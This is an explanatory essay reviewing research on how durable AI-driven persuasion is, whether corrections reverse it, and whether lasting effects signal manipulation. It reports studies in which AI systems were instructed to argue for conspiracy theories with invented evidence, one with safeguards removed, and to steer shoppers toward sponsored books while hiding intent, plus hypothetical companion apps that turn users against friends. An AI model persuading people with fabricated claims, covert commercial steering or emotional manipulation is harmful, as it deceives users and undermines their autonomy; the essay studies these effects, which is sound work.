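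Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again one month after the first of their three experiments. Among people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained from one round of conversations and 42% from another. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The immediate effect of a conversation was therefore about 10 points, so roughly 4 points would have been left after a month.

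*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer follow-up. In three experiments on ten British policy questions, participants had text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The humans ranged from ordinary survey workers to professional canvassers and world champion debaters, and many could earn cash bonuses for doing well. The control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

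In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in these three experiments rated the same policies again. Between five and ten months had passed, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

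By follow-up, the AI effect was small but still distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), while the human effect was not (−1.1 to 1.9). This doesn't show that persuasion by AI fades more slowly, because if the true human effect at follow-up was at the top of its interval, 26% of the initial effect remained, compared with 14% for AI. The clearer result is that AI's lead over humans shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5.

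Hackenburg and colleagues did not register the follow-up in advance, but they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments. People who had talked to AI systems were about as likely to return for it as people who had talked to humans. The researchers also argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

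A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Around four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Here too, the result of the action remained after the change in motive was no longer detectable, because the charity kept the money from the first round.

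At these rates, the congestion-charge voter's 12-point change would shrink to about 4 or 5 points after a month and less than 2 after ten months. But these figures are averages. An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone stayed about 2 points from where they would otherwise have been, or that one person in ten stayed 19 points away and the rest went back completely. The second case would be much more worrying for reversibility, because a few people would have changed their minds for good.

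### One half-life does not fit both figures

It is tempting to summarise results like these with a half-life. Under exponential decay, a retained share of 36% to 42% after 30 days gives a half-life between

30 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.36) ≈ 20 days

and

30 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.42) ≈ 24 days.

Even with the longer of these half-lives, an effect would halve 12.5 times in 300 days. The 12.9 points in the 2026 experiments would have shrunk to about 0.002 points, but the researchers found 1.9, almost a thousand times more. The ten-month figure instead implies a half-life of about 106 days, which would leave 82% of the effect after a month, about twice the share that remained in 2025.

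Sampling error in the later survey cannot explain the gap. Even if the true effect at ten months was 0.4 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, the half-life would be about 60 days, and 71% of the effect should have remained after a month. Some people answered after only five months, but that cannot explain it either, because a 24-day half-life would have left 0.2 points by then.

Curves that fall quickly and then flatten fit better. The table compares the two half-lives with two such curves. In the first, 14% of the effect lasts and the rest halves every 17 days. The second is a power curve, in which the share of the effect left after t days is (1 + t)^(−0.27).

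| | After 30 days | After 150 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 22 days | 39% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Half-life of 106 days | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 14% lasts, the rest halves every 17 days | 39% | 14% | 14% |
| Power curve | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Reported | 36–42% (2025) | | 14% (2026) |

Both flattening curves are compatible with the data, since 21% is within the margin of error of the ten-month figure. They differ most in the middle, so surveying a large group five months after the conversation would help to show whether part of the effect stops fading or just fades more and more slowly.

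The two reported figures come from different experiments, so they may not lie on the same decay curve. The 2025 one-month figure is for GPT-4o alone, which used one of eight persuasion strategies at random. The 2026 experiment also included newer models, all the models were instructed to supply information, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. These later conversations may have had a more lasting effect, with more than 42% of it remaining after a month. But a constant half-life would require the share retained at one month to have doubled, and there is no evidence for that. The safer working assumption is that most of a change in political opinion fades within weeks and a small part lasts for most of a year.

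### More facts, accurate or not

These conversations were persuasive mainly because of the number of factual claims in them. In the 2026 experiments, unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, close to the 40 that the congestion-charge voter read. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 sets of conversations, each with a particular type of human persuader or AI system. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the sets (R² = 0.89). Because this finding is about averages, nobody could use it to predict how much a particular person will change her mind.

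Accuracy made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers counted only the accurate claims, the figure dropped from 89% to 75%. If participants had seen through the false claims, one would expect the figure to rise, because those claims would have added only noise to the count. Participants also had hardly any sense of when a persuader was misleading them. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

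Falsehoods do not seem to be especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information in 2025, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. However, a system pushed to produce many facts tends to get more of them wrong. When instructed to argue from information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate.

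One of the 2026 experiments limited AI systems to the pace of human debaters, with messages of around 50 words and a delay of about a minute and a half before each reply. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12, the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the AI systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The limit also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the claims. But participants' ratings fell most for how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, and less for how well they felt understood, which fits the idea that the information persuaded them.

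The researchers offer several explanations and cannot yet choose between them. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular voter, or voters might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last explanation would be the most troubling for the criterion that influence be easy to resist, because the voter would be responding to the length of the list, and checking any single item would not tell her whether a long list means a strong case.

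Coppock expected the effects of new information to last longer than those of a change in emphasis. The conspiracy conversations, which depended on facts, fit that expectation. The policy conversations fit it much less well, because they were also full of facts but most of their effect disappeared. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, which a few pieces of good evidence can undermine, whereas support for a policy depends on many considerations that people keep hearing about. Another is that the system in the conspiracy studies responded to the reasons participants gave for their belief. Both explanations are guesses. Testing them would require using the same model for both kinds of conversation and following up on the same dates.

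### Humility and unaided fact-checking

Some researchers have tried to change how people think rather than their views on one topic. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, studied intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two conversations with GPT-4.1. In the first, which lasted at least 12 minutes, the system explained intellectual humility, asked open questions about it and had participants give their own examples. The second was equally long but about another topic, such as pets.

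Humility rose by 0.19 points more in the first group than in the second, on a seven-point scale. That is about 3% of the scale's range, but a moderate effect for a trait that hardly changes by itself. Fourteen days later the difference was still 0.19 points, and Mahjabin and Baten calculate that 102% of the effect remained.

"No detectable decay" is compatible with a substantial loss, because the confidence interval for the loss between the two surveys extends to 0.09 points, about half of the effect. The flattening curve with a 17-day half-life would leave 63% of an effect after two weeks, so the effect on humility could have been fading as fast as effects on political opinions without the study detecting it. Some participants may also have simply remembered the right answer two weeks later, since the system had taught them to be willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence and the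 questionnaire asked whether they reconsider their opinions when they see new evidence.

If people did become more willing to revise their beliefs, they should also find it easier to reverse other changes of mind produced by an AI system. The study measured only self-reports, so it is still unknown whether they actually revised any beliefs more readily.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) reported much less favourable results in a study of fact-checking, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. They asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a system built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without help. Of the 105 people who started, 67 provided complete and reliable data.

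Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average with the system's help, but the improvement did not carry over to new items. Unaided accuracy right after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants spotted fewer fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, also fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but that could be chance.

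Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the system or were tired after using it. Accuracy partly recovered between sessions, which is consistent with this. But everyone in the study used the system, so we can't tell how accuracy would have changed over three sessions without it. Boredom with the task might have lowered accuracy just as much. The study does support the narrower claim that repeatedly correcting someone's beliefs about particular stories need not make her better at judging new ones on her own, even if she keeps the corrected beliefs.

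### What nobody has measured yet

Nearly all of these studies measured the effect of one conversation, or of a few conversations on different subjects. Someone who uses an AI system every day may hear the same slant again before the first effect has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Suitable data are starting to appear. In *Talk2AI* (2026), participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI system over four weeks. Whether many small changes accumulate over longer periods is a separate question from how fast one of them fades.

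Deeper values have also received little attention, since most follow-ups concern a policy or a factual claim. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is an exception. Changes in values could last longer than changes in opinion. If a conversation leads a man to care less about his privacy, he might share more, choose friends who do the same and read things that confirm his new outlook, and these habits would sustain the change after he had forgotten the conversation. A slight change in his opinion of one tax would not have such effects.

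Reviews of the field do not show how long these changes last. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and humans. They recorded each study's model, subject and message length, among other details, but not how long after the message the researchers measured its effect.

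The ten-month follow-up is longer than earlier ones in studies of AI persuasion, which stopped at one or two months. Following people for more than a year would be expensive, because detecting a small remaining effect takes a very large sample. With 2,782 people, the standard error at ten months was about 0.74 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect with the same design, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.36, which would take roughly 12,000 respondents at follow-up. They would have to recruit considerably more at the start, since about three in ten original participants missed the ten-month survey.

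## Can a belief that an AI system has changed be changed back?

Most of the change in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded without anyone trying to reverse it. Someone can also correct the persuaded person by giving her evidence against what she heard. Unlike fading, a correction can be timed to come before the referendum and aimed only at the false claims.

For a correction to work, the congestion-charge voter has to suspect that the AI system misled her, find evidence against what it told her, and be persuaded by it. In a laboratory, researchers can raise the suspicion and supply the evidence themselves. Experiments with AI systems have therefore mostly tested whether people are persuaded by a correction when they are shown it.

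### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory and out again

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each to an AI system that argued either for the theory or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The second had 814 and used the standard version. The instructions allowed the systems to invent evidence, and the conversations typically took five or six minutes.

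Everyone who had heard the case for the theory then went through a correction. They read a notice that the system might have used false information and confirmed that they understood it. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, with the full transcript and the first system's instructions, then rebutted each false claim. Participants then rated their belief again. The table shows how far average belief was from its starting point.

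| Version of GPT-4o | After the case for the theory | After the correction | After only the case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

The correction lowered belief by roughly 18 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. The figures come from separate calculations, so they do not add up exactly. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the persuasion, since participants ended up more sceptical than they started.

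The return to the starting point is encouraging, but it does not prove that the false case had no lasting effect. The correction contained new arguments against the theory, which would probably have lowered belief even in someone who had never heard the case for it. People who heard only the case against ended about 6 points lower than the corrected group in the first experiment and about 10 points lower in the second. Some of that gap could be a lasting effect of the false case, or the correction could have been a weaker argument because it only rebutted particular claims. No group received the correction alone, so the experiments can't separate these explanations.

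The experiments also lacked a control group that received no persuasion. Participants gave their last rating right after the correction, and Costello and colleagues do not report surveying them again. Someone who has just confirmed that a system probably misled her may also feel she ought to lower her rating.

A further experiment makes it less likely that people adopt the view of whichever system they talked to last. Three newer AI systems, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o again supplied the corrections, this time to everyone, including people who had heard arguments against the theory. The corrections reversed the effect of conversations that promoted conspiracies but not of those that debunked them. GPT-4o could correct the newer systems' claims even though it is older, but it had the transcript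 to work from.

Rebutting false claims helps less when the system has misled people with true ones. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 in a third where they had told the system to use only accurate arguments. If the voter heard 40 true claims that all favoured the charge, a corrector would find no errors to list and would have to work out what the system had left out.

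### What corrections leave behind

Older experiments give more reason to expect that part of a changed belief will remain after it is corrected. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked participants to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them that they were doing well or badly. The researchers then revealed that they had decided on this feedback in advance, regardless of the participants' answers. Participants who had been told they were doing well still rated their ability more highly than those who had been told they were doing badly. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

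One explanation is that people had already thought of reasons why the feedback was true. A woman who hears that she is good at the task may remember that she has always been perceptive about people, and she still has this memory after the feedback is withdrawn. A fuller debriefing, which also warned participants about belief perseverance, removed much of the effect. The voter could be in a similar position if the AI system told her that shop takings rose in a city with a congestion charge. She may have concluded that pedestrians spend more than drivers, and she might not question that conclusion after learning that the figure was false.

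Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found a related effect in 1994 with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read short reports, one of which implied that carelessly stored flammable materials had caused the fire. A later report retracted this. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the retracted information kept influencing people's reasoning even when they demonstrably remembered the retraction. For example, they might still mention the flammable materials when asked what could have caused the explosions. This is called the continued influence effect, and warning people about it in advance does not remove it.

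The standard experiment compares people who read a false claim and a correction, people who read only the false claim, and people who never read the claim. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, people who read a correction typically rely less on the false claim, but often still rely on it more than people who never saw it. A meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), also found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but do not fully eliminate it. Their effect depends on factors including their coherence, their timing and how often people have encountered the false claim.

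Retracted claims do not always leave a detectable residue. *Did he or didn’t he?* reports three experiments on retracted claims about a person. Across the three experiments combined, the retracted claims had an estimated effect of 0.25 standard deviations on later inferences (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.52) and −0.13 on how likeable the person seemed (−0.35 to 0.09). Both results are compatible with no residue, but the one for inferences is also compatible with a fairly large one.

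Some influence can also remain because the original effect was large, even if the correction works as well as usual. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation by about the same amount, but some of the negative misinformation's influence remained because it had initially affected attitudes more. For example, a correction that removes 8 points would eliminate an 8-point change in attitude but leave 4 points of a 12-point change.

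The effect of a correction may also fade sooner than the effect of the claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment with about 600 people that varied whether they read misinformation, whether they read a correction, and whether there was a delay. Without a delay, the correction accounted for 49% of the variation in how much people relied on the misinformation, after setting aside other factors. With a delay, it accounted for only 7%. The misinformation itself accounted for 43% without a delay and 15% with one. This resembles the sleeper effect, in which a reason to distrust a message fades before the message does. The lack of a later survey in the conspiracy experiments is therefore a serious gap.

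These results conflict less with the conspiracy experiments than they seem to, because a retraction in the warehouse story is only a sentence or two, while GPT-4o answered each false claim in a conversation. Rani and colleagues, in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, summarise research suggesting that people need a coherent explanation to replace the one they are giving up. A conversation has more room for such an explanation than a short retraction does.

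The two kinds of study also measure different things. Costello and colleagues asked people how likely a theory was to be true. Studies of continued influence usually measure what people infer, and a person can rate a claim as false but still reason from it. The voter might say the figure for shop takings was wrong, then mention busier shops as an advantage of the charge ten minutes later. A rating alone would not show this, so a good test of reversal should include both kinds of question.

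### Why people may not look for a correction

Outside a laboratory, people have to notice that they might need correcting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, some through an ordinary search page and others with the help of an AI system. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the system to promote these books, 61% of the people using it chose one, compared with 22% of those using the search page. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the system to hide its intent, it was less persuasive, but only 15% reported noticing bias.

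Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

The 5-point drop probably understates how much the news mattered to the people it concerned, because many participants had not chosen a sponsored book. Suppose 35% of a group kept their book and 61% of those people had a sponsored one. They would make up about 21% of the group, so if the whole drop came from them, nearly a quarter of them changed their minds. Keeping the book may also have been sensible, since someone can be glad of a book that a salesman pushed on her. Participants learned only that the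 system had steered them, and nobody gave them a reason to think another book was better.

Telling people about an influence may help even less with opinions. Scientific American reports on an experiment in which an AI system gave people biased writing suggestions. The researchers warned some participants beforehand and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers. This suggests that the rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments mattered more than the notice before them, though nobody has tested the two separately.

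People are also poor at noticing that their opinion has changed. In an experiment that Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell published in 1970, students wrote essays against their own view of how much control students should have over their courses. The researchers then asked some of them what they had thought before writing. These students tended to recall a view close to their new one, although they had recently recorded a different one.

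Later research has found similar errors in memory for other judgements. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task. Their memories had shifted about a third of a standard deviation toward their actual performance.

Feeling sure of one's memory may not protect against hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes a follow-up in which people judged how probable the true outcomes of various scenarios had been. Their average was 43% for scenarios they said were new to them. Compared with that, it was about 11 points higher for scenarios they recognised and 25 points higher where they claimed to remember their earlier answers exactly. The result is suggestive at most, because only 36 responses fell into that last group and people were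 judging probabilities rather than reporting attitudes.

If the voter went from 42 to 54 but remembers starting at 50, she will think the conversation moved her by 4 points instead of 12, so she has little reason to look for a correction. She may also trust the system more than she did before. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people who had heard the case for the theory, and by 0.37 points among those who had heard the case against it. If she had written down her opinion before the conversation, she could at least see how far she had moved.

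Weakness at any of these steps limits the overall correction. Suppose 22% of people notice a slant, half of those look for the other side, and what they find removes 80% of the change. If the average change is 12 points, correction would undo 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 12, or about 1 point, even though it works very well for the people who look for the other side.

### A trial that would measure reversal cost

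Researchers could measure how reversible such a change is by randomly dividing people into three groups. A control group chats with an AI system about something unrelated, a second group has a persuasive conversation, and a third has the same persuasive conversation followed by a correction. Everyone answers the same questions at the start, at the end of the session and a month later. The results might look like this, with invented averages for support for the congestion charge:

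| Group | At the start | End of the session | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Persuasion | 42 | 54 | 47 |
| Persuasion and correction | 42 | 43 | 44 |

The difference between the corrected group and the control group is the residue, here 1 point at first and 2 points after a month. The difference between the corrected group and the persuaded group shows how much the correction achieved beyond fading. In this example it removed 11 points on the day, but a month later the corrected group was only 3 points better off than it would have been without the correction. The correction would therefore be much more valuable to someone voting the next morning than to someone voting in a month.

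Two points is a reasonable residue to look for, since it is about what Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months of fading. The number of people required in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where d is the difference to detect and σ is the residual standard deviation, meaning how much people's later answers still vary once the researchers have allowed for their earlier ones. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ = 15 and d = 2,

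n = 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 4 ≈ 880.

If σ were 20, each group would need about 1,570 people. Detecting a 1-point residue with σ = 15 would take about 3,500 per group. If people returned at the same rate as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the trial would have to start with about 1,280 people per group, or roughly 3,850 in total.

Even if a study found no residue, there could still be one. With 880 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out a 2-point residue, but an estimate of 1 point would not.

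A group that receives only the correction would be worth adding. If the correction lowers support by 5 points among people who never heard the persuasion, a complete reversal should leave the corrected group at 37, not 42. A corrected group that ended at 42 would seem to have fully recovered, but the persuasion would still be raising its support by 5 points.

All this measures the effect of a correction that people have to sit through. To learn how much effort reversal takes in ordinary life, the researchers could give another group only a link to the correction, and record how many people open it and how long they spend on it. If only 20% read it and it removes 11 points for each of them, the group's average falls by 2.2 points. Even if the correction took only ten minutes, reversal would then be hard in practice for most people, as with the form for leaving a pension plan.

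The trial poses an ethical problem because the second group goes a month without a correction. Before participants left, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory. Researchers could avoid the problem by using accurate arguments about an ordinary policy question, with the strongest arguments on the other side as the correction. But this would not show whether people recover from false claims, which is the more worrying case.

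### Who would supply the correction?

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments required the transcript and the persuader's instructions. Outside a laboratory, usually only the company that runs the system has both. It could notify users when it finds that its system has misled them, as carmakers notify owners about faulty brakes. But that would mean admitting to customers that its product had deceived them, and if the slant was deliberate, the company would not want to correct it.

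A thorough correction also takes effort. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that make mistakes, the researchers told all participants at the end which statements had been inaccurate, using a "truth sandwich" that states the facts before and after the false claim. They also handed out educational material on health and nutrition and let participants ask questions. A company is unlikely to do this much for every user unless someone requires it to.

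The voter could paste the conversation into a competitor's system and ask what is wrong with it, which would take a minute or two. The competitor has no reason to protect the first company. But its system would not have access to the first system's instructions, and it might have the same slant if it was trained on similar data. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so the people most easily misled by one system may also be the easiest for another to correct or mislead again.

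Journalists and fact-checkers are more independent, but they cannot see private conversations, and each voter may have heard different claims. They can publish a general fact sheet, but in the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, Costello and colleagues found that an AI conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs more than a static fact sheet did. One advantage of a fact sheet is that the voter's friends can read it too.

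Friends may not realise that someone who has been persuaded of a false belief needs correcting. In their experiment with newer AI systems, Costello and colleagues asked participants what they would post on social media. After hearing the case against a conspiracy theory, the share who said they would post against it rose by about 22 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, the share who said they would post in its favour rose by at most 9 points. Reluctance to post limits how far a false belief spreads, but it also gives fewer people the chance to challenge it.

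People do not necessarily resist correction. The researcher David Rand said on Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* that people who believe conspiracy theories may not be motivated to look for contrary evidence, but would not necessarily ignore it. Large studies cited in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence* found that corrections rarely backfire. In the chatbot study's own experiment, though, some participants became more committed to their original position when a chatbot gave them facts framed in terms of values opposed to their stance. An AI system could also teach people to distrust anyone who contradicts it, which would make a later correction much less likely to work.

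## Does it count against an influence that its effects last?

Suppose that a year after her conversation, the voter still supports the congestion charge, and hearing the case against it has barely weakened her support. The AI system may have manipulated her, or she may have heard good arguments and thought about them carefully. Whether her lasting support is a reason for suspicion depends on how often the effects of legitimate influence last too.

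### Why a lasting effect can look suspicious

If the system did mislead her, it matters how long the effect lasts. If she holds a false belief about traffic for two weeks, it may never affect what she does, but over two years it could influence how she votes and what she tells her friends. Durability therefore makes a wrongful influence worse, but that doesn't mean a durable influence is likely to be wrongful.

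Some improper influences do seem likely to last. Conditioning can make a person like or dislike something, without giving any reasons, by repeatedly pairing it with something pleasant or painful. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo expect attitudes formed without much thought to be short-lived, but grant that enough repetition might make them persist. A companion app that is especially warm whenever a man complains about his friends could leave him with a lasting dislike of them.

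Dependence can also make an effect last. Someone who gets all her political news from one AI system may hold the same opinion for years because the system keeps reinforcing it. A survey after a year would not distinguish that opinion from one she could defend on her own. Following people who stop using the system would help, because an opinion that depended on it should then start to fade.

### Careful thought makes attitudes last too

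Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model partly to explain why some changes of attitude outlast others. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the content of a message. On the central route to persuasion, a person compares the arguments with what she already knows and judges their merits. On the peripheral route, she responds to a cue such as the speaker's expertise or charm. For example, one person might judge a proposed tax reform by working out her own taxes under the new rules, while another trusts the minister. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and a person's place on it depends on how motivated and able she is to think about the message.

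According to the model, attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against later counterarguments. A person who evaluates several arguments keeps returning to her existing beliefs on the subject, which strengthens the connections between those beliefs and makes her new attitude easier to recall. She also has material for answering challenges. Petty and Cacioppo add that her sense of having thought hard may make her more confident.

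In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) tested a similar prediction from her own theory with 183 students. They read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular view, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. All the students expected to discuss a topic at a later session, and for some it was the topic of the interview, which gave them a reason to think carefully about it. About ten days later, an experimenter phoned them, supposedly for a campus opinion survey, and asked for their views again. The table shows how far their opinions had moved on a 15-point scale.

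| Topic students expected to discuss | Administrator | Straight after | Ten days later | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the interview | Likeable | 2.48 | 2.78 | 112% |
| The one in the interview | Unlikeable | 1.88 | 1.54 | 82% |
| A different one | Likeable | 2.59 | 1.65 | 64% |
| A different one | Unlikeable | 1.18 | 1.00 | 85% |

Only the fall from 2.59 to 1.65 was statistically significant. As the model would predict, it occurred among students who had little reason to think about the arguments and had heard them from someone they liked.

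Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes*, report a similar pattern. Their 76 students in Madrid read either seven strong arguments about the benefits of South American immigration or a message about swipe cards. Those who read about immigration rated immigrants about one point more favourably on a nine-point scale, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. Two days later, after adjusting for the first ratings, the researchers found an effect of the message only among those who did enjoy it. Because the researchers measured this trait and could not assign it, some other difference between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't may explain the result.

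### Doubts about the model

These experiments give the model only modest support. In Chaiken's experiment, the number of arguments had a significant effect only on students who expected to discuss the topic, and the administrator's likeability only on those who did not. But the differences between the two groups were not significant. Students who expected to discuss the topic and read six arguments from the unlikeable administrator were presumably persuaded by the content, yet their opinion change fell from 3.28 points to 2.15, which goes against the model. That drop could be due to chance, since each subgroup had only 20 to 26 students.

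More recently, Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, tried to show that thinking makes attitudes resistant to change. The experiments were meant to vary how much people thought about a message and, separately, how much they believed they had thought about it. Participants then read an opposing message. Neither factor clearly made their first attitudes more resistant, though Lindenberger notes that the experiments may have changed people's thinking too little to provide a good test.

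Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) question whether there are two routes. They argue that cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. A speaker's expertise, for example, is a reason to believe what he says about traffic. If this view is right, a person could form a lasting opinion by thinking hard about whom to trust, without examining any argument about the charge.

Even if the model is correct, influence that works through careful thought can still be illegitimate. Petty and Cacioppo say that people who seek the truth may not find it, that thinking can be biased, and that researchers sometimes fabricate the information in their strong arguments. A voter who thinks carefully about invented figures could keep her conclusion for years. Cárdaba and colleagues describe experiments in which people used stereotypes to judge an individual. Those who thought more reached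 judgements that were no more extreme but harder to change.

It is also hard to tell which route an AI system has used when it persuades with many factual claims. Petty and Cacioppo imagine an advertisement listing 20 reasons to buy a brand of cigarettes. Some older smokers might assess the reasons, while teenagers who don't smoke might just be impressed by how many there are.

### How far durability should change a judgement

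Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the question precise. Let M mean that an influence was manipulative and L that its effect lasted. Then

P(M | L) = P(L | M) × P(M) / [P(L | M) × P(M) + P(L | not M) × P(not M)]

Lasting effects are evidence that an influence is manipulative only if they are more common among manipulative influences than among legitimate ones. Showing that manipulation often has lasting effects is not enough, because legitimate influence might have them just as often.

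Suppose that 1,000 conversations changed someone's mind and that 200 of them, or 20%, were manipulative. Suppose also that the effect lasted in 30% of the manipulative conversations (60) and 40% of the legitimate ones (320). Then 60 of the 380 lasting effects, or about 16%, came from manipulation, so learning that an effect lasted should make an observer slightly less suspicious. Of the 620 effects that faded, 140, or about 23%, came from manipulation, so learning that an effect faded should make her slightly more suspicious.

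If the two rates were reversed, durability would raise the probability only slightly, from 20% to 25%. For it to reach 50%, lasting effects would have to be four times as common among manipulative influences as among legitimate ones.

Nobody knows how often the effects of manipulative and legitimate influence last, and the rates probably vary with the kind of influence. For a single conversation, the elaboration likelihood model gives some reason to expect legitimate persuasion to last longer. Companion apps that people use every day may be different, because the manipulative ones could work by creating dependence. If effects lasted in 60% of manipulative cases and 30% of legitimate ones, learning that an effect had lasted would raise the probability of manipulation from 20% to 33%.

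We could learn more by comparing how long people keep true and false beliefs that an AI system has given them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, another version of their paper on arguing people into conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conversations promoting each kind of belief. But they corrected the false beliefs straight away, so nobody knows how long those would have lasted.

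### Four cases

Lasting and brief effects can each come from legitimate or manipulative influence.

| | Legitimate | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | A retired man learns how a common telephone fraud works and hangs up on such callers for years | A companion app gradually turns a user against his friends |
| Brief | A neighbour gives accurate reasons for keeping the library open, and the listener soon forgets them | A companion app makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, and she stays for three more minutes |

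In the fraud case, the warning is meant to last, because it would be useless if it wore off before the fraudster rang. A summary of *Consumer Psychology and Attitude Change* (Haugtvedt, Shakarchi and colleagues, 2004) for people who work on fraud prevention gives the goal as attitudes that resist future change. It suggests having people imagine the benefits of hanging up before anyone advises it, so that the arguments seem to be their own. A fraudster could use the same technique by asking the man to imagine what he would do with his profits. The difference is that the warning is true, while the fraudster is lying about the profits.

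The app that turns a man against his friends does lasting damage, but it was already treating him badly on the first evening, before anyone could have known whether the effect would last. It exploited his wish for company and gave him no good reason to think less of his friends. If he had deleted it the next day and forgotten it, the harm would have been much smaller, but the app would still have manipulated him.

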